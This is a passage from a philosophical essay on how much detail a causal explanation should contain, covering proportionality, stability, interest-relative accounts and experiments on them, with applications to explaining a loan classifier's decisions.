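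Franklin-Hall raises this hope herself, then rejects it by building the background conditions into the cause. Her variable takes one value in every complete set of circumstances in which Sophie would peck (a red target with light and working nerves, or food and moving air, and so on) and the other value in all remaining circumstances. Its two values match the two outcomes, it covers every possibility, and it is stable because no background conditions are left to change. It satisfies all the criteria, so there is nothing to balance, yet the explanation it gives amounts to little more than "she was in one of the situations in which she pecks".

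Interventionists require cause and effect to be logically independent, which may rule out that last phrase. But this doesn't rule out the long list of lights, nerves and air currents, because the list never mentions pecking. In Molière's joke, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a power to induce sleep. Franklin-Hall remarks that interventionists must hold that part of what is wrong with this explanation is that it contains too much information.

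In Ana's case, stability doesn't count against a broader description, even at first. The claim that she was denied because "her ratio was above 0.40 or she had three missed payments" holds whatever else changes, because the model uses no other information. The claim about the ratio alone fails when she has three missed payments. Stability therefore favours the either-or claim, and so does exhaustivity, although that claim tells Ana only that her application was one of those the model denies.

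This part of the objection stands. None of the replies shows that stability can keep a cause from growing too broad.

### Natural properties and things we can control

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists must limit which variables they allow. They could allow only the variables scientists use, but she objects that the philosopher's theory would then be "a puffed-up science report". She takes two other proposals more seriously.

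One proposed limit is to admit only variables that track natural properties. The idea comes from David Lewis, who held that some properties mark real divisions in the world and others, such as "red or recently tickled", are artificial combinations. Franklin-Hall is wary because in practice we would identify natural properties by looking at what scientists already cite. Blanchard adds that it is unclear how anyone could know that current science has found the natural ones, and that interventionists value their theory partly because it avoids such metaphysics. In the loan model, a debt ratio above 0.40 is not a natural property by any ordinary standard, since someone at the bank chose the number. A limit that excluded it would exclude a very good explanation of Ana's denial.

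John Campbell proposes preferring variables whose values we can ourselves change at present. We can alter what people do by talking to them, but we can't easily do it by rearranging their neurons, so his proposal favours psychological explanations of behaviour. Franklin-Hall objects that the right explanation would then change with our equipment, and that astronomers explain things nobody can manipulate. As she describes it, the restriction also allows the wrong variables, since a trainer can easily control whether Sophie gets "a red target, food or tickling".

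### Blanchard's reply: adding shades and adding causes

Blanchard accepts that interventionists need exhaustivity but thinks Franklin-Hall has misread why they want it. For interventionists, to explain an event is to identify interventions that would have changed it, so one explanation is better than another if it identifies all the same interventions and some more.

"Red rather than another colour" is better than "scarlet rather than cyan" in this way. Cyan is a colour other than red, so the "red" explanation already implies that Sophie would not have pecked at a cyan target. It also implies that she would not have pecked at a blue target but would have pecked at a crimson one.

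The either-or explanation is not better than "red" in this way. It adds that Sophie wouldn't have pecked without a red target, food, tickling or stimulation, but it omits that changing only the colour of the target would have stopped her. It is consistent with someone tickling her chin, in which case a blue target would have made no difference.

One might object that nobody was tickling Sophie, so painting the target blue would have made the either-or false. Blanchard agrees, but he denies that painting the target is an intervention on the either-or variable. An intervention must fully control the variable it sets, and whoever paints the target has no control over whether someone else tickles the pigeon. He also warns against thinking that an explanation should list whatever would guarantee that the event didn't happen. By that standard the either-or would be the better explanation, since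 only the absence of every cause guarantees that Sophie doesn't peck. Interventionists ask what would have prevented this particular peck as things stood, and a change of colour would have been enough.

The two kinds of broadening differ in how the added possibilities relate to the original ones. Crimson and olive green are *alternatives* to scarlet because the target can have only one colour at a time, whereas tickling is *distinct* from colour because it can occur with any colour or none. Blanchard therefore revises exhaustivity so that, other things being equal, an explanation is better if it covers all the values of its rival's cause variable and also correctly describes what would have happened at alternatives to those values. Covering distinct causes does not make an explanation better.

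Another of his examples illustrates the rule. Suzy throws a rock at a window at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better description than "3.8 rather than 2" because it covers the other speeds that would have broken the window. Adding "or a bomb went off nearby" does not improve it, because a bomb is not another speed.

So far, "red" and the either-or explanation are tied. To favour "red", Blanchard adds the principle that an explanation shouldn't point people towards interventions that would have been useless. He calls this specificity, though it has nothing to do with fine control. The either-or explanation violates the principle because naming food and tickling as possible reasons suggests that withholding the food or stopping the tickling might have prevented the peck. Neither would have, since there was no food and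 no tickling. "Red" doesn't mislead in this way, even if it is itself an either-or, short for "scarlet or crimson or some other red". Whichever shade the target had, giving it a colour other than red would have stopped Sophie.

Blanchard worries that the principle might now demand too much detail. "A red target" could mean a red tile or a red shirt, and dyeing a shirt in the next room wouldn't have affected the pigeon. He answers that the phrase refers to the particular object in front of the pigeon, which seems right about ordinary speech. He concedes that if two colleagues both know that the lab has a red triangle and a red square, one should tell the other which it was.

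For explanations of single events, this reply blocks the step from "red" to the either-or cause. Franklin-Hall's argument works only if covering any extra possibility counts towards exhaustivity, and interventionists have a reason, independent of the pigeon example, to count only some. For the general question "why do pigeons peck?", however, Blanchard thinks a list of all the causes is a perfectly good answer.

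### Separate variables for separate causes

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, also responds to critics of proportionality and stability. As Blanchard reports it, the argument concerns general causal claims. We could draw the causes of Sophie's pecking as three variables, for red targets, tickling and food, each with its own arrow to pecking, or as one variable that combines them, with a single arrow. Only the diagram with three arrows shows that we could still make Sophie peck by tickling or feeding her if a permanent blindfold stopped colours from affecting her. It also shows that we can change each cause without changing the others.

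Woodward's reply partly answers Franklin-Hall, who said that a network citing "scarlet or cyan" could be as complete as one citing "red or not red". To make the first network complete, we would have to add the missing shades as further variables, and those can't vary independently, because a target that is scarlet can't also be crimson. A diagram that gives them separate arrows therefore misrepresents them. Her argument still works against a network that has one variable with a value for every shade, since that network omits nothing. The reply gives us reason to reject the lumped cause but no reason to prefer "red" to the full list of shades, and the revised principle (P\*) doesn't supply one either.

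McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, keeps (P) as it is and adds two background constraints on the variables. A variable must be *exhaustive*, which for her means that it always takes at least one of its values, and *exclusive*, which means that it takes at most one. Both constraints are relative to the possibilities that a claim presupposes. Her exhaustivity constraint is weaker than Franklin-Hall's, since the values need to cover only the possible states of the thing described, such as the colours a paint chip might have. The variable "scarlet or cyan" fails because the chip might have been beige. It would pass next to a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, and there it would be true that Sophie pecked because the chip was scarlet. Likewise, "0.50 rather than 0.35" would cover every possibility relevant to Ana if her lenders offered her only two repayment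 plans, at 1,200 and 840 a month.

McDonald mainly defends the strict view, that a cause must be proportional to its effect, against the charge that it makes everyday claims false. Critics say that on this view consuming hemlock caused Socrates' death but drinking it didn't, because eating it would also have killed him. She replies that he could have eaten and drunk hemlock on the same occasion, so eating and drinking belong in separate variables. If we hold fixed that he didn't eat any, he dies if and only if he drinks it.

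McDonald's constraints deal well with "scarlet or cyan", but it is less clear whether they exclude the either-or cause. Its two values, "at least one of these" and "none of these", can't both hold, and one of them always does, so it satisfies both constraints as she defines them. It conflicts only with her further remark that things which could occur together need distinct variables. If that remark forbids us to put red targets and tickling under a single value, McDonald makes the same distinction as Blanchard, who also says what we lose by ignoring it.

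### Rival accounts of abstraction

Franklin-Hall thinks that every causal theory of explanation faces some version of this problem, so it matters whether the rivals of interventionism do better. Brad Weslake argues that abstract explanations are better because they apply to a wider range of possible situations. Michael Strevens holds that a good explanation leaves out whatever the event didn't need in order to happen. Both ideas explain the preference for "red" over "scarlet", but Blanchard points out that both also favour the either-or cause. It applies to more pecks than "red" does, and the target didn't need to be red, since food would have done as well. Weslake has written about the difficulty himself.

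Strevens limits breadth by weighing generality against cohesion, which is roughly whether the cases an explanation covers bring about the effect in the same kind of way. Red targets of all shades work through Sophie's eyes, and food and tickling don't, so "red" is cohesive and a description that also covers food and tickling isn't. This gives the right verdict on the pigeon, but it requires a standard for how alike two causal processes must be to count as the same kind. Blanchard avoids this requirement because he needs to know only whether two circumstances could have occurred together, and whether changing one of them alone would have made a difference.

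### Three applicants with the same explanation

The loan model shows what Ana loses if the bank gives her the either-or explanation. Suppose the bank also denies Carla, who has a low debt ratio but three missed payments, and Dev, who has a high ratio and three missed payments.

| Applicant | Ratio | Missed payments | Decision if only the ratio changes, to 0.35 | Decision if only the missed payments change, to 0 |
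|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 1 | approval | denial |
| Carla | 0.30 | 3 | denial | approval |
| Dev | 0.50 | 3 | denial | denial |

"Your ratio was above 0.40 or you had at least three missed payments" is true of all three applicants. Each can learn from it that a low ratio together with a clean record would have brought approval. But Ana can't learn from it that lowering her ratio would have been enough, so she might spend weeks trying to get her one missed payment removed from her record, which would not have changed the decision. "Your ratio was above 0.40" identifies the change that would have reversed it.

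The ratio merges two distinct variables, her income and her debt payments, so a ban on such mergers would rule out the best explanation as well as the worst. Blanchard's reasoning doesn't require that ban. A large enough rise in income alone would have brought Ana's ratio down to 0.40 whatever her payments were, and so would a large enough cut in payments alone, whatever her income was. Citing the ratio therefore doesn't point her to a change that would have been useless, whereas citing the either-or may. Excluding variables on this ground limits which ones are admissible, as Franklin-Hall demanded, but the limit comes from the purpose of explanation and doesn't rely on natural properties or on the tools we happen to have.

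Dev's case is harder. Neither change alone would have helped him, so by the simple test neither his ratio nor his missed payments explains the denial. Blanchard discusses a vote with the same structure, in which one supporter is enough to pass a measure and two people support it. Interventionists generally say that each vote is a cause, because it would have made the difference if the other person had voted against. Likewise, Dev's ratio is a cause because it would have mattered if he had missed fewer payments. Blanchard thinks that with this amendment his principle still prefers "red" to the either-or when Sophie both sees a red target and feels a tickle. That seems doubtful, since the principle applies only if the extra causes fail the amended test, and the tickle passes it. The bank should tell Dev both that his ratio was too high and that he had missed too many payments, because he would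 have had to change both.

Even for Ana, the either-or is useful as part of the rule. If she cuts her ratio to 0.35 but misses two more payments in the meantime, the model will deny her again. Blanchard reaches a similar conclusion about a puzzle in which bridges join four islands and a walker wants to cross each bridge exactly once and finish where she began. She can't if any island has an odd number of bridges. If two islands do, a full explanation names them, but it should also keep the general statement about "any island". Otherwise someone might try to fix the problem by removing one bridge from each of those two, and leave the other two with an odd number. Hitchcock's two-part form likewise gives Ana both the specific fact, that her ratio was 0.50, and the general rule, that the model denies anyone whose ratio is above 0.40 or who has missed three payments.

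### Breadth within a single feature

Blanchard's distinction between alternatives and distinct causes doesn't stop a description from becoming too broad within one feature. Suppose the bank changes its model so that it also denies applicants with a ratio below 0.05, because they have too little history of borrowing. Ana's denial could then be explained by her ratio being above 0.40 rather than between 0.05 and 0.40, or by its being outside that range rather than inside it. Ratios below 0.05 are alternatives to the others, so Blanchard's version of exhaustivity favours the second explanation. His specificity principle doesn't rule it out, because moving her ratio into the range would have reversed the decision whichever side it was on. But the second explanation doesn't tell Ana whether she has too much debt or too little, so she is in the same position as the farmer who hears that his field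 got either 3 units of water or 22.

Some philosophers would require each value of a variable to cover an unbroken stretch of possibilities, as the reds do on the colour wheel. That would rule out "outside the range". A simpler remedy is to use three values (below, inside and above the range), so that Ana learns where she stood and nothing about the decision is left out. Clause (b) of (P) forbids this, because moving from below the range to above it doesn't change the outcome. The revised principle (P\*) allows it, but doesn't rank the three-valued variable above the two-valued one.

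Stability also remains a problem for anyone who adopts Blanchard's principles, because they apply only when other things are equal. In the original loan model, other things aren't equal, since "ratio above 0.40 or three missed payments" is more stable than "ratio above 0.40". To prefer the narrower explanation, we have to say either that stability matters less here than telling Ana what she could have changed, or that stability gained by lumping distinct causes together doesn't count in a claim's favour. The second answer fits our reason for valuing stability. We want stable relationships so that we can rely on them when we act, and Ana can't act on this one until she knows which half of it applies to her.

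## Leaving out detail that matters a little: purposes and human preferences

The bank's model has a sharp cutoff at a debt ratio of 0.40, so someone who knows which side of it Ana is on can ignore her exact ratio. Lung cancer risk has no such cutoff, since it rises with the amount a person smokes and may differ slightly between brands. People still say simply that smoking causes lung cancer.

David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo raise this problem for Woodward in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on his book *Causation with a Human Face*. Suppose that smoking twenty Marlboros a day for ten years is slightly more dangerous than smoking as many cigarettes of another brand. Woodward's revised principle, (P\*), prefers the cause variable that represents more of what the effect depends on, so it always counts against dropping a detail that makes some difference. Here it favours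 a variable that separates the brands over one with only the values "smoker" and "non-smoker".

The problem is especially awkward for Woodward because he treats how people ordinarily reason as evidence of how they should reason. He thinks evolution and learning have fitted their causal thinking to their goals. If people habitually leave out small differences, he has to explain why his principle requires including them.

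### Four ways out

Kinney and Lombrozo list four possible responses:

1. The habit is a poor guide in this case, and people should keep the detail.
2. Some other merit, most obviously simplicity, makes up for the lost information.
3. People don't really discard information when they reason about causes.
4. Proportionality needs amending so that it permits some loss.

Against the first, they point out that Woodward values informative causes because they help us control things. Someone determined to avoid lung cancer gets all the control she wants by not smoking any brand. The second seems plausible to them, but Woodward had described this kind of simplicity as merely "descriptive", which suggests that he wouldn't count it as a merit of a causal claim. They find the third unlikely, though at the time they knew of no direct test. That leaves the fourth, and they mention several existing proposals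 that either fix a tolerable amount of loss or let a person's goals determine it.

Woodward replied in the same exchange that he had been thinking of cases with practically no loss, such as the pressure of a dilute gas. The exceptions there involve molecular arrangements so rare that their total probability is zero, so a physicist can call the loss insignificant without asking what anyone wants to do with the gas. Sophie's case is similar, because "red" is no harder to say than "scarlet" and leaves out nothing about when she pecks.

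He agreed that smoking is different, and that he hadn't tried to deal with such cases in the book. He distinguished two reasons for accepting a real loss. "Smoking causes lung cancer" applies to many more situations than a claim about twenty Marlboros a day, so we may be trading one goal of causal reasoning for another. Or we may only be saving ourselves the trouble of collecting, remembering or passing on the detail. He doubted that there is one correct rate at which to trade proportionality against wider application or saved effort. If people all made these trades in much the same way, we could ask why, but if everyone made them differently, he thought it would tell us little to say that each person has a utility function, a numerical scale of how much they value each result.

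The reply deals with thermodynamics, but it concedes a lot, because Woodward's theory is mainly about statistical claims such as the one about smoking. For those claims, (P\*) determines the level of detail only if nothing else matters.

### What the detail is worth

Kinney published the fourth response in 2019, but he had already worked out a version of it in *Getting the details just right* (Kinney 2018). His example involves a patient called Jones, who has lung cancer, and a life-insurance agent called Smith. Kinney asks whether we should say that Jones became ill because he is a smoker or because he smoked a certain number of cigarettes. On his account, an explanation has the right amount of detail for a person if it includes all the information that the person would pay for and none that they regard as worthless.

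Decision theory puts a figure on this. The value of learning a variable O, for someone who must choose an action a, is

$$\text{VOI}(O) = \sum_o p(o)\,\max_a E(u \mid a;o) \;-\; \max_a E(u \mid a)$$

where u is the person's utility and E its expected value. The first term is what they can expect if they learn O before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they choose without it. A coarser variable is good enough when its value is as high as that of the finer one.

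Suppose Smith gains 1,000 on a policy if the client stays free of lung cancer and loses 9,000 if not. Another agent, Reid, charges more, so she gains 1,500 or loses 8,500. Both draw their clients from the same population.

| Client | Share of clients | Chance of lung cancer | Smith's expected gain from selling | Reid's expected gain from selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-smoker | 1/2 | 1% | 900 | 1,400 |
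| light smoker | 1/4 | 12% | −200 | 300 |
| heavy smoker | 1/4 | 20% | −1,000 | −500 |
| any smoker | 1/2 | 16% | −600 | −100 |

An agent who knows nothing about a client sells to everyone. An agent who knows whether the client smokes sells only to non-smokers. When Smith and Reid know the client's exact smoking category, Smith still turns away all smokers, but Reid accepts light smokers. Their average gains per client are therefore as follows.

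| What the agent knows | Smith | Reid |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 150 | 650 |
| smoker or non-smoker | 450 | 700 |
| non-smoker, light or heavy | 450 | 775 |

Smith would pay up to 300 to learn whether a client smokes and nothing more to learn how much. Reid would pay up to 50 to learn whether the client smokes and up to another 75 to learn how much. So "because he is a smoker" has the right amount of detail for Smith, but Reid needs to know whether Jones smoked lightly or heavily. The facts about smoking and cancer are the same for both agents, and merging light and heavy smokers loses about 0.004 bits of information about cancer. Any measure that considers only the relation between cause and effect would therefore give the same result for Smith and Reid.

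Measures in bits are a special case of this approach. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), consider someone whose only goal is to predict the effect, and whose score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happens. For that person, the value lost by using a coarser variable equals the mutual information lost. Anyone who measures proportionality in bits in effect assumes an interest in accurate prediction for its own sake.

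The proposal also changes how a computer should group the states of a cause. Causal feature learning merges two states only if they have exactly the same effect. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) object that this separates some states that a person's goals favour merging, and they offer a version that takes those goals into account.

### Whose interests?

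In *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations*, Kinney calls his measure "interest-relative" and doesn't regard this as a defect. Franklin-Hall had called a standard of detail that doesn't depend on anyone's interests a "holy grail" for philosophy of science. Kinney thinks such a standard isn't worth looking for. He writes that which theories are true depends on nature, but there are many ways of stating a truth, and what we care about will always guide the choice between them.

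Woodward accepts that proportionality is pragmatic in the sense that it serves the end of control, but not that it depends on "the idiosyncrasies of particular people's interests". Kinney and Lombrozo doubt that he can separate the two. They argue that "smoking causes lung cancer" is itself valuable to us because we want to avoid cancer, and not everyone has to share that concern.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. On Kinney's account, interests don't affect which causal claims are true, only which true claim serves a person best. Once we have specified the person's options, payoffs and beliefs, we can calculate which claim that is. The number of cigarettes doesn't become irrelevant just because Reid finds it boring. Proportionality was always relative to a chosen effect, and Kinney makes it relative to a chosen decision as well.

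The beliefs cause more trouble than the payoffs. If Reid wrongly thought that all smokers ran the same 16 percent risk, she would pay nothing to learn how much Jones smoked. "Because he is a smoker" would then count as the right explanation for her, even though the more detailed one could make her money. Calculating the value of the detail from the true probabilities instead would restore some of the objectivity Woodward wants, but only someone who already knew those probabilities could apply the test.

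The bank is in that position with Ana. She may be convinced that her one missed payment got her application rejected, and so unwilling to pay anything to learn about the limit on debt ratios. The bank knows better because it has the model, but it doesn't know whether she could take a second job, refinance her loan or do neither. This strengthens Hitchcock's argument for citing a picture's exact weight, which is that the figure is useful for many purposes. Someone who can't tell what the listener will do with an explanation has a reason to keep detail that most listeners won't need.

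### Experiments on stability

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments follow the three criteria, and the evidence is most direct for stability. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) contrast a gene whose mutations lead to alcoholism only in certain social and economic circumstances with one whose mutations cause breast cancer regardless of circumstances. Such cases are hard to test because an unstable cause is usually also weaker on average. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a cause can be unstable without being weaker on average. For example, one drug might raise everyone's chance of recovery by 30 percentage points, while another raises it by 60 points in half the patients and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is the same, but only the first drug's effect is stable.

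In the first of three experiments, Vasilyeva and colleagues held average strength constant in this way, and participants were still more willing to endorse causal and explanatory claims about stable relationships. The second experiment showed that this wasn't because the stable claims applied to more cases. In the third, people who read about a medical intervention were more willing to consider it for themselves if its effect didn't depend on a background factor, though the researchers excluded more than a third of those they tested. The preference seems to develop early. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children aged four to seven and found that their reliance on stability changed with age in several kinds of task.

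These results support Woodward's claim that people care about stability as such. They don't show how much instability people will accept for a shorter claim.

### Experiments on detail

Kinney and Lombrozo tested that trade-off in six experiments with nearly 2,400 American adults recruited online. In the first, 450 people read about a fictional insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, larvae developed blue wings 70 percent of the time in a warm, dry tank and 1 percent of the time in a cold tank. In a warm, humid tank, the figure was 70, 85 or 98 percent, depending on the reader's assigned group. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, among them "raising Bricofly larvae in a warm tank causes them to develop blue wings" and the same claim about a warm, humid tank.

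The second experiment had 483 participants and used 55 percent for the warm, dry tank. Participants rated the shorter claim before they saw the competing claims. The last column gives the share of people who rated the shorter claim above the one about humid tanks.

| Experiment | Blue wings, warm and dry | Blue wings, warm and humid | Bits lost by omitting humidity | Prefer the shorter claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
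| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 70% | 85% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 1 | 70% | 98% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 55% | 85% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 55% | 98% | 0.11 | 2% |

When humidity made no difference, people rated the shorter claim higher on average. At a loss of 0.01 bits they rated the two claims about equally, and at larger losses they rated the detailed claim higher. People therefore seem to tolerate a small loss, which makes the third way out hard to defend. But their preference for brevity was mild, since even when humidity was irrelevant, fewer than four in ten strictly preferred to leave it out.

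A larger loss mostly raised the rating of the detailed claim and left the shorter claim's rating about where it was, above the midpoint. Philosophers who think disproportionate causal claims are false would expect people to reject the shorter claim, and participants didn't. Kinney and Lombrozo assume that participants regarded both claims as true, but they admit that their results don't establish this.

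A rival explanation is that people prefer the cause that makes the biggest difference to the effect's probability. The third experiment, with 458 participants, used temperature ranges to distinguish this preference from a concern about losing information. In two scenarios, merging "moderately cold" and "moderately warm" into "moderate" gave the same advantage in difference-making, but it lost information in only one. People preferred the detailed claim when merging lost information and the merged claim when it didn't, as the information account predicts.

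The fourth experiment tested Kinney's idea about purposes. Participants imagined stocking a pharmacy with headache medicines. Type-1 Reptol, a fictional ingredient, worked for 85 or 98 percent of patients, Type-2 Reptol for 70 percent, and another ingredient for 1 percent. Some participants were told to stock anything that helped at least 50 percent of patients, so the type of Reptol didn't matter to their decision, while for others the threshold was 80 percent, so it mattered. Given the same data, people with the lower threshold rated "Reptol causes reductions in the severity of headaches" about as highly as the claim about Type-1 Reptol, and people with the higher threshold clearly preferred the claim about Type-1. More than half of the roughly 800 participants failed comprehension checks, so the analysis covers only 372, but the researchers report a similar overall pattern with everyone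 included.

In the fifth experiment, 400 people wrote down in their own words what they had learned. People were more likely to distinguish between the types of Reptol if the type mattered for them, and more likely to write something like "Reptol of either type is effective", which mentions the distinction only to dismiss it, if it didn't. Neither group was significantly more likely to write the plain coarse claim, "Reptol reduces headaches", so this experiment gives weaker evidence that people forget or ignore the detail than its summary suggests.

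The last experiment varied the price of detail. In a game, 202 players could buy either a card stating that mushrooms are stronger remedies than flowers or one that ranked all five remedies. When the cards cost the same, a large majority bought the ranking. When the ranking cost 20 coins more, many bought the short card instead, especially if the mushrooms differed little from one another. In another version, with 182 players, price again affected the choice, but the amount of information the short card left out had no significant effect.

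Kinney and Lombrozo found little evidence that it mattered whether a claim was shortened by merging values of a cause (proportionality) or by omitting a background condition (stability). They take this to support their view that both criteria come down to information loss. The result is consistent with that view, but failing to find a difference in a few simple stories isn't strong evidence that there is none.

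### Explaining a single event

These experiments concern general claims, such as what makes Bricoflies' wings blue. Kinney and Lombrozo stress that explaining a particular event is a different task and may follow different norms, so their results don't apply directly to Ana's denial.

The limited evidence on single events is mixed. According to Kinney and Lombrozo, Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues found in 2017 that people prefer concrete explanations to abstract ones even when the extra detail doesn't help to predict the effect. But Thomas Blanchard, Dylan Murray and Lombrozo ran experiments on causal exclusion, the problem about mental causes that Yablo tried to solve, and *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* reports that they found people sometimes favour the higher-level claim over the most specific one. This second result fits the views of Michael Strevens and Yablo, who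 would have to explain away the first.

Joseph Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder asked some participants to explain why items belonged to their categories. These participants relied more than others on a single feature that fitted most cases, and less on an awkward either-or rule that fitted all of them. The study, *The hazards of explanation*, describes this as overgeneralizing. The finding bears on the either-or causes that Franklin-Hall constructed, because people who avoid either-ors may avoid useful ones too.

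### Preferring an explanation and choosing well

Woodward's view of ordinary reasoning suggests that experiments like these could help us work out how much detail we ought to give. But people can like an explanation that serves them badly. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, describe how people prefer complex explanations of complex things, yet make better choices if they get only the information they need.

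Kinney and Lombrozo's main results concern ratings, written summaries and purchases, and don't show that people who chose the coarser description then made better decisions. The strongest argument that the pharmacy workers were right to ignore the type of Reptol comes from decision theory, and it would be just as strong if every participant had insisted on mentioning the type. The results also don't answer Woodward's question about uniformity. With identical data and a loss of 0.01 bits, about a fifth of participants preferred the shorter claim, and the data don't show that either they or the others were mistaken.

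A description can also be useful to the person who chooses it without being a good one. Kinney and Lombrozo note that people sort one another into coarse groups, by race or gender for instance, and that whether such a grouping is acceptable may depend on whether the goals behind it are acceptable. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, they ran four experiments with 1,323 participants on claims that cited, for example, either a neighbourhood or an affluent neighbourhood as a cause. They found evidence that listeners who know what data a speaker has can infer what the speaker values from how finely the speaker describes the cause.

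When a bank tells Ana only that she is a high-risk applicant, it gives her a description suited to its decision about whether to lend rather than her decision about what to change before she applies again.

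## From causes in the world to the inputs of a classifier

The bank could tell Ana something more useful than "high-risk", because it can edit her application and run the model again to find out exactly what would have changed its decision. The insurance agent can't rerun Jones's life without cigarettes to see whether Jones would have stayed healthy.

A model is therefore unusually easy to study by interventionist standards. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine neuroscientists who could record and alter any part of a brain as precisely as they liked. Researchers often have that kind of access to artificial neural networks, limited only by available computing power. If nobody retrains the model and it uses no random numbers, the same edit gives the same result every time.

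The background conditions are also easier to survey. Nobody can list every circumstance in which smoking might fail to cause cancer, but the loan model receives only three numbers, so the background to any one of them is the other two. Large models also have a complete list of inputs, but nobody can try every combination, since twenty features with ten possible values each allow $10^{20}$ applications.

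Something that doesn't cause an event in the world can still cause a model's prediction of it. A barometer's needle doesn't cause the weather, but it may well cause us to pack an umbrella, as Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt remark in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014). Likewise, if a forecasting model receives the barometer reading, moving the needle by hand would change its forecast.

### Woodward's theory applied to black boxes

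In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), Buijsman (2022) applied Woodward's theory to models too complicated to follow step by step. His definition adapts the minimal conditions for explaining an event. A generalisation about the model must be right, within a chosen margin of error, about the actual input and at least one other input that leads to a different output.

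The causes of a classifier's output are its inputs, whatever their role in the world. The length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height, but it does explain the output of a program that calculates the height from the shadow.

Buijsman requires a generalisation because a single contrast can be true and still leave us puzzled. One image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but classified the same photograph correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Knowing that it would have been right with a red shovel, we still can't tell whether yellow matters only on shovels, or only when it fills most of the picture. If the classifier outputs "banana" whenever yellow dominates the image, that rule covers this mistake and many others.

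The evidence for preferring rules is mixed. Buijsman cites a study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues in which people who got a rule for each decision were better at identifying the decisive factor than people who got no explanation, but no better at predicting what the system would do. People who got two contrasting cases for each decision did no better at either task. The researchers suspected that their rules, which each covered a single decision, were too narrow.

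Several popular tools fall short of this definition. LORE, for example, might output one rule that the model denies a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and another that it would approve one with an income above 900, but neither rule covers an income of 850. SHAP always uses its baseline as the contrast, which may not be the comparison anyone had in mind. Buijsman still thinks such tools are useful, for instance for discovering that a model relies on something irrelevant.

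Buijsman compares the depth of explanations by how abstract their variables are, how accurate their generalisations are and how broadly those generalisations apply. He also adopts Blanchard's principle against mentioning causes that made no difference to the case, to keep abstraction in check.

For Buijsman, an explanation's breadth includes whether it applies to more than one model. Some classifiers recognise the tench, a fish popular with anglers, by the fingers holding it, because the training photographs nearly always show someone holding the fish. "The model relied on a feature that happened to go with the right answer in its training data" explains this and also explains why a hiring system rejects women for engineering jobs. But this explanation is broader partly because it explains something different. The training data explain why the model treats fingers as a sign of tench, while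 the fingers in a particular photograph explain its output for that photograph. He concedes that nobody has yet defined which other models are relevant.

Later work has continued to explain classifiers' decisions by their causes. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that giving someone's reasons for a decision presupposes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models don't have. On this view, a bank that lists the "reasons" why its model refused an application is listing causes.

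### Predictive groups and causal groups

Woodward's theory doesn't include a method for finding the right variables in an input such as a photograph, which consists of thousands of pixels. Causal feature learning was designed for this. It puts two inputs in the same group if setting either one has the same effect on the outcome. One illustration of the method uses simple black-and-white images that may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither.

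Two hidden coin tosses determine an image. The image contains a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads, and a horizontal bar if the second does. Some behaviour, such as pressing a button, is more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar. It is also more likely when the first coin lands heads, whatever the image looks like.

Suppose the probability of pressing the button is 0.1, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar and 0.3 if the first coin lands heads. The middle column of the table gives the probability for someone who only observes the images. The last column gives it when an experimenter makes the image by hand, so that the first coin has an even chance of heads whatever the image shows.

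| Bars in the image | Probability when observed | Probability when set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The images fall into four groups when we only observe them, but into two when we intervene on them, those with a horizontal bar and those without. The vertical bar helps us predict the behaviour but has no effect on it, just as a barometer's needle helps us predict the weather without affecting it.

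Here each causal group consists of whole predictive groups. Chalupka and colleagues proved that this holds in almost all cases, a result they call the Causal Coarsening Theorem. The exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. If heads on the first coin added 0.4, as a horizontal bar does, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5, but drawing them by hand would give 0.3 and 0.7 respectively.

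The theorem implies that one experiment for each predictive group is enough to find the causal groups. The example therefore needs only four experiments, however many images there are. We couldn't learn from observation alone which of the four groups to merge, although *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* describes the theorem as showing that observational data can replace experiments.

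The inventors also trained a neural network to switch the behaviour on or off by editing images. At first, nearly 40 percent of its edits failed. After twenty rounds of training on the results, about 6 percent failed. The network had learned to change the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one.

A model has nothing like the first coin, since only the input affects its output. The predictive and causal groups are therefore the same for whole inputs, but the difference returns when we consider one feature at a time. Applicants with high debt ratios may often have missed a payment or two, in which case one missed payment predicts a denial among the bank's customers. Yet changing the number of missed payments from one to zero in an application would never change the decision.

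### When the coarsest group is the decision itself

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, setting the input to a particular application makes denial either certain or impossible. Causal feature learning applied to whole inputs therefore produces only two groups, the applications the model denies and those it approves. The result is disappointing because the only explanation it gives Ana is that her application was in the group the model denies.

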